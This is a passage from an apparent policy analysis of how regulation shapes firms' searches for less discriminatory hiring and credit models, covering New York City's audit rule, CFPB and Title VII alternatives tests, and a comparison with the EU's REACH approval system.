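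Local rules can also have little effect in practice. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit results for only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. But outsiders can't tell whether a company that posts no audit has no such tool or is ignoring the law. An AI law could solve this by making developers file a short statement even when they think they are exempt.

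### Whether companies kept searching

No direct evidence shows whether lenders stopped looking for fairer models after federal pressure eased. The closest evidence concerns special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans on easier terms to groups that have had trouble getting credit. In August 2026, federal regulators issued guidance forbidding these programmes. Place (2026) reports in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* that some banks had already dismantled theirs because they expected the change.

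Banks respond to signals from regulators, as chemical companies did when ECHA listed a substance. But these programmes openly favoured particular groups, which made them easy to attack. A bank searches for a fairer model internally, so it could continue the search without attracting attention.

Lenders have some reasons to keep searching. They already own the software and can make money from a model that finds more good borrowers. Mortgage lenders can still face private lawsuits under the Fair Housing Act, and any lender can face a state investigation. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that relies in good faith on an official CFPB rule, even if a court or a later administration overturns the rule. A lender that stopped searching in 2026 may therefore face little risk from a future CFPB for what it did in the meantime.

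Keeping records of a search has also become riskier. In January 2025, a file showing that a lender had compared the racial disparities of several models would have helped satisfy a federal examiner. By late 2026, a lender's lawyers might worry that the same file would look like evidence of decisions based on race. Some companies may therefore search less, and others may search but write little down, and public data would not show either change.

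The form of the law affected how quickly this happened. The CFPB could remove the alternatives test for credit by changing a regulation, but the test for employment is in Title VII itself, so only Congress can repeal it. Workers can also sue under Title VII without the government's help, but that right is worth much less when claimants almost never prove an alternative.

REACH depends less than discrimination law on officials' willingness to bring cases, because a company needs permission to keep using a listed substance. If officials lose interest in enforcing discrimination law, a lender can keep using its existing model. A legislature that wanted an AI alternatives test to survive a change of government could write the test into the statute and require approval for the most dangerous features. It could also let states and injured people enforce the test and give them access to the developer's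 records of rejected designs.
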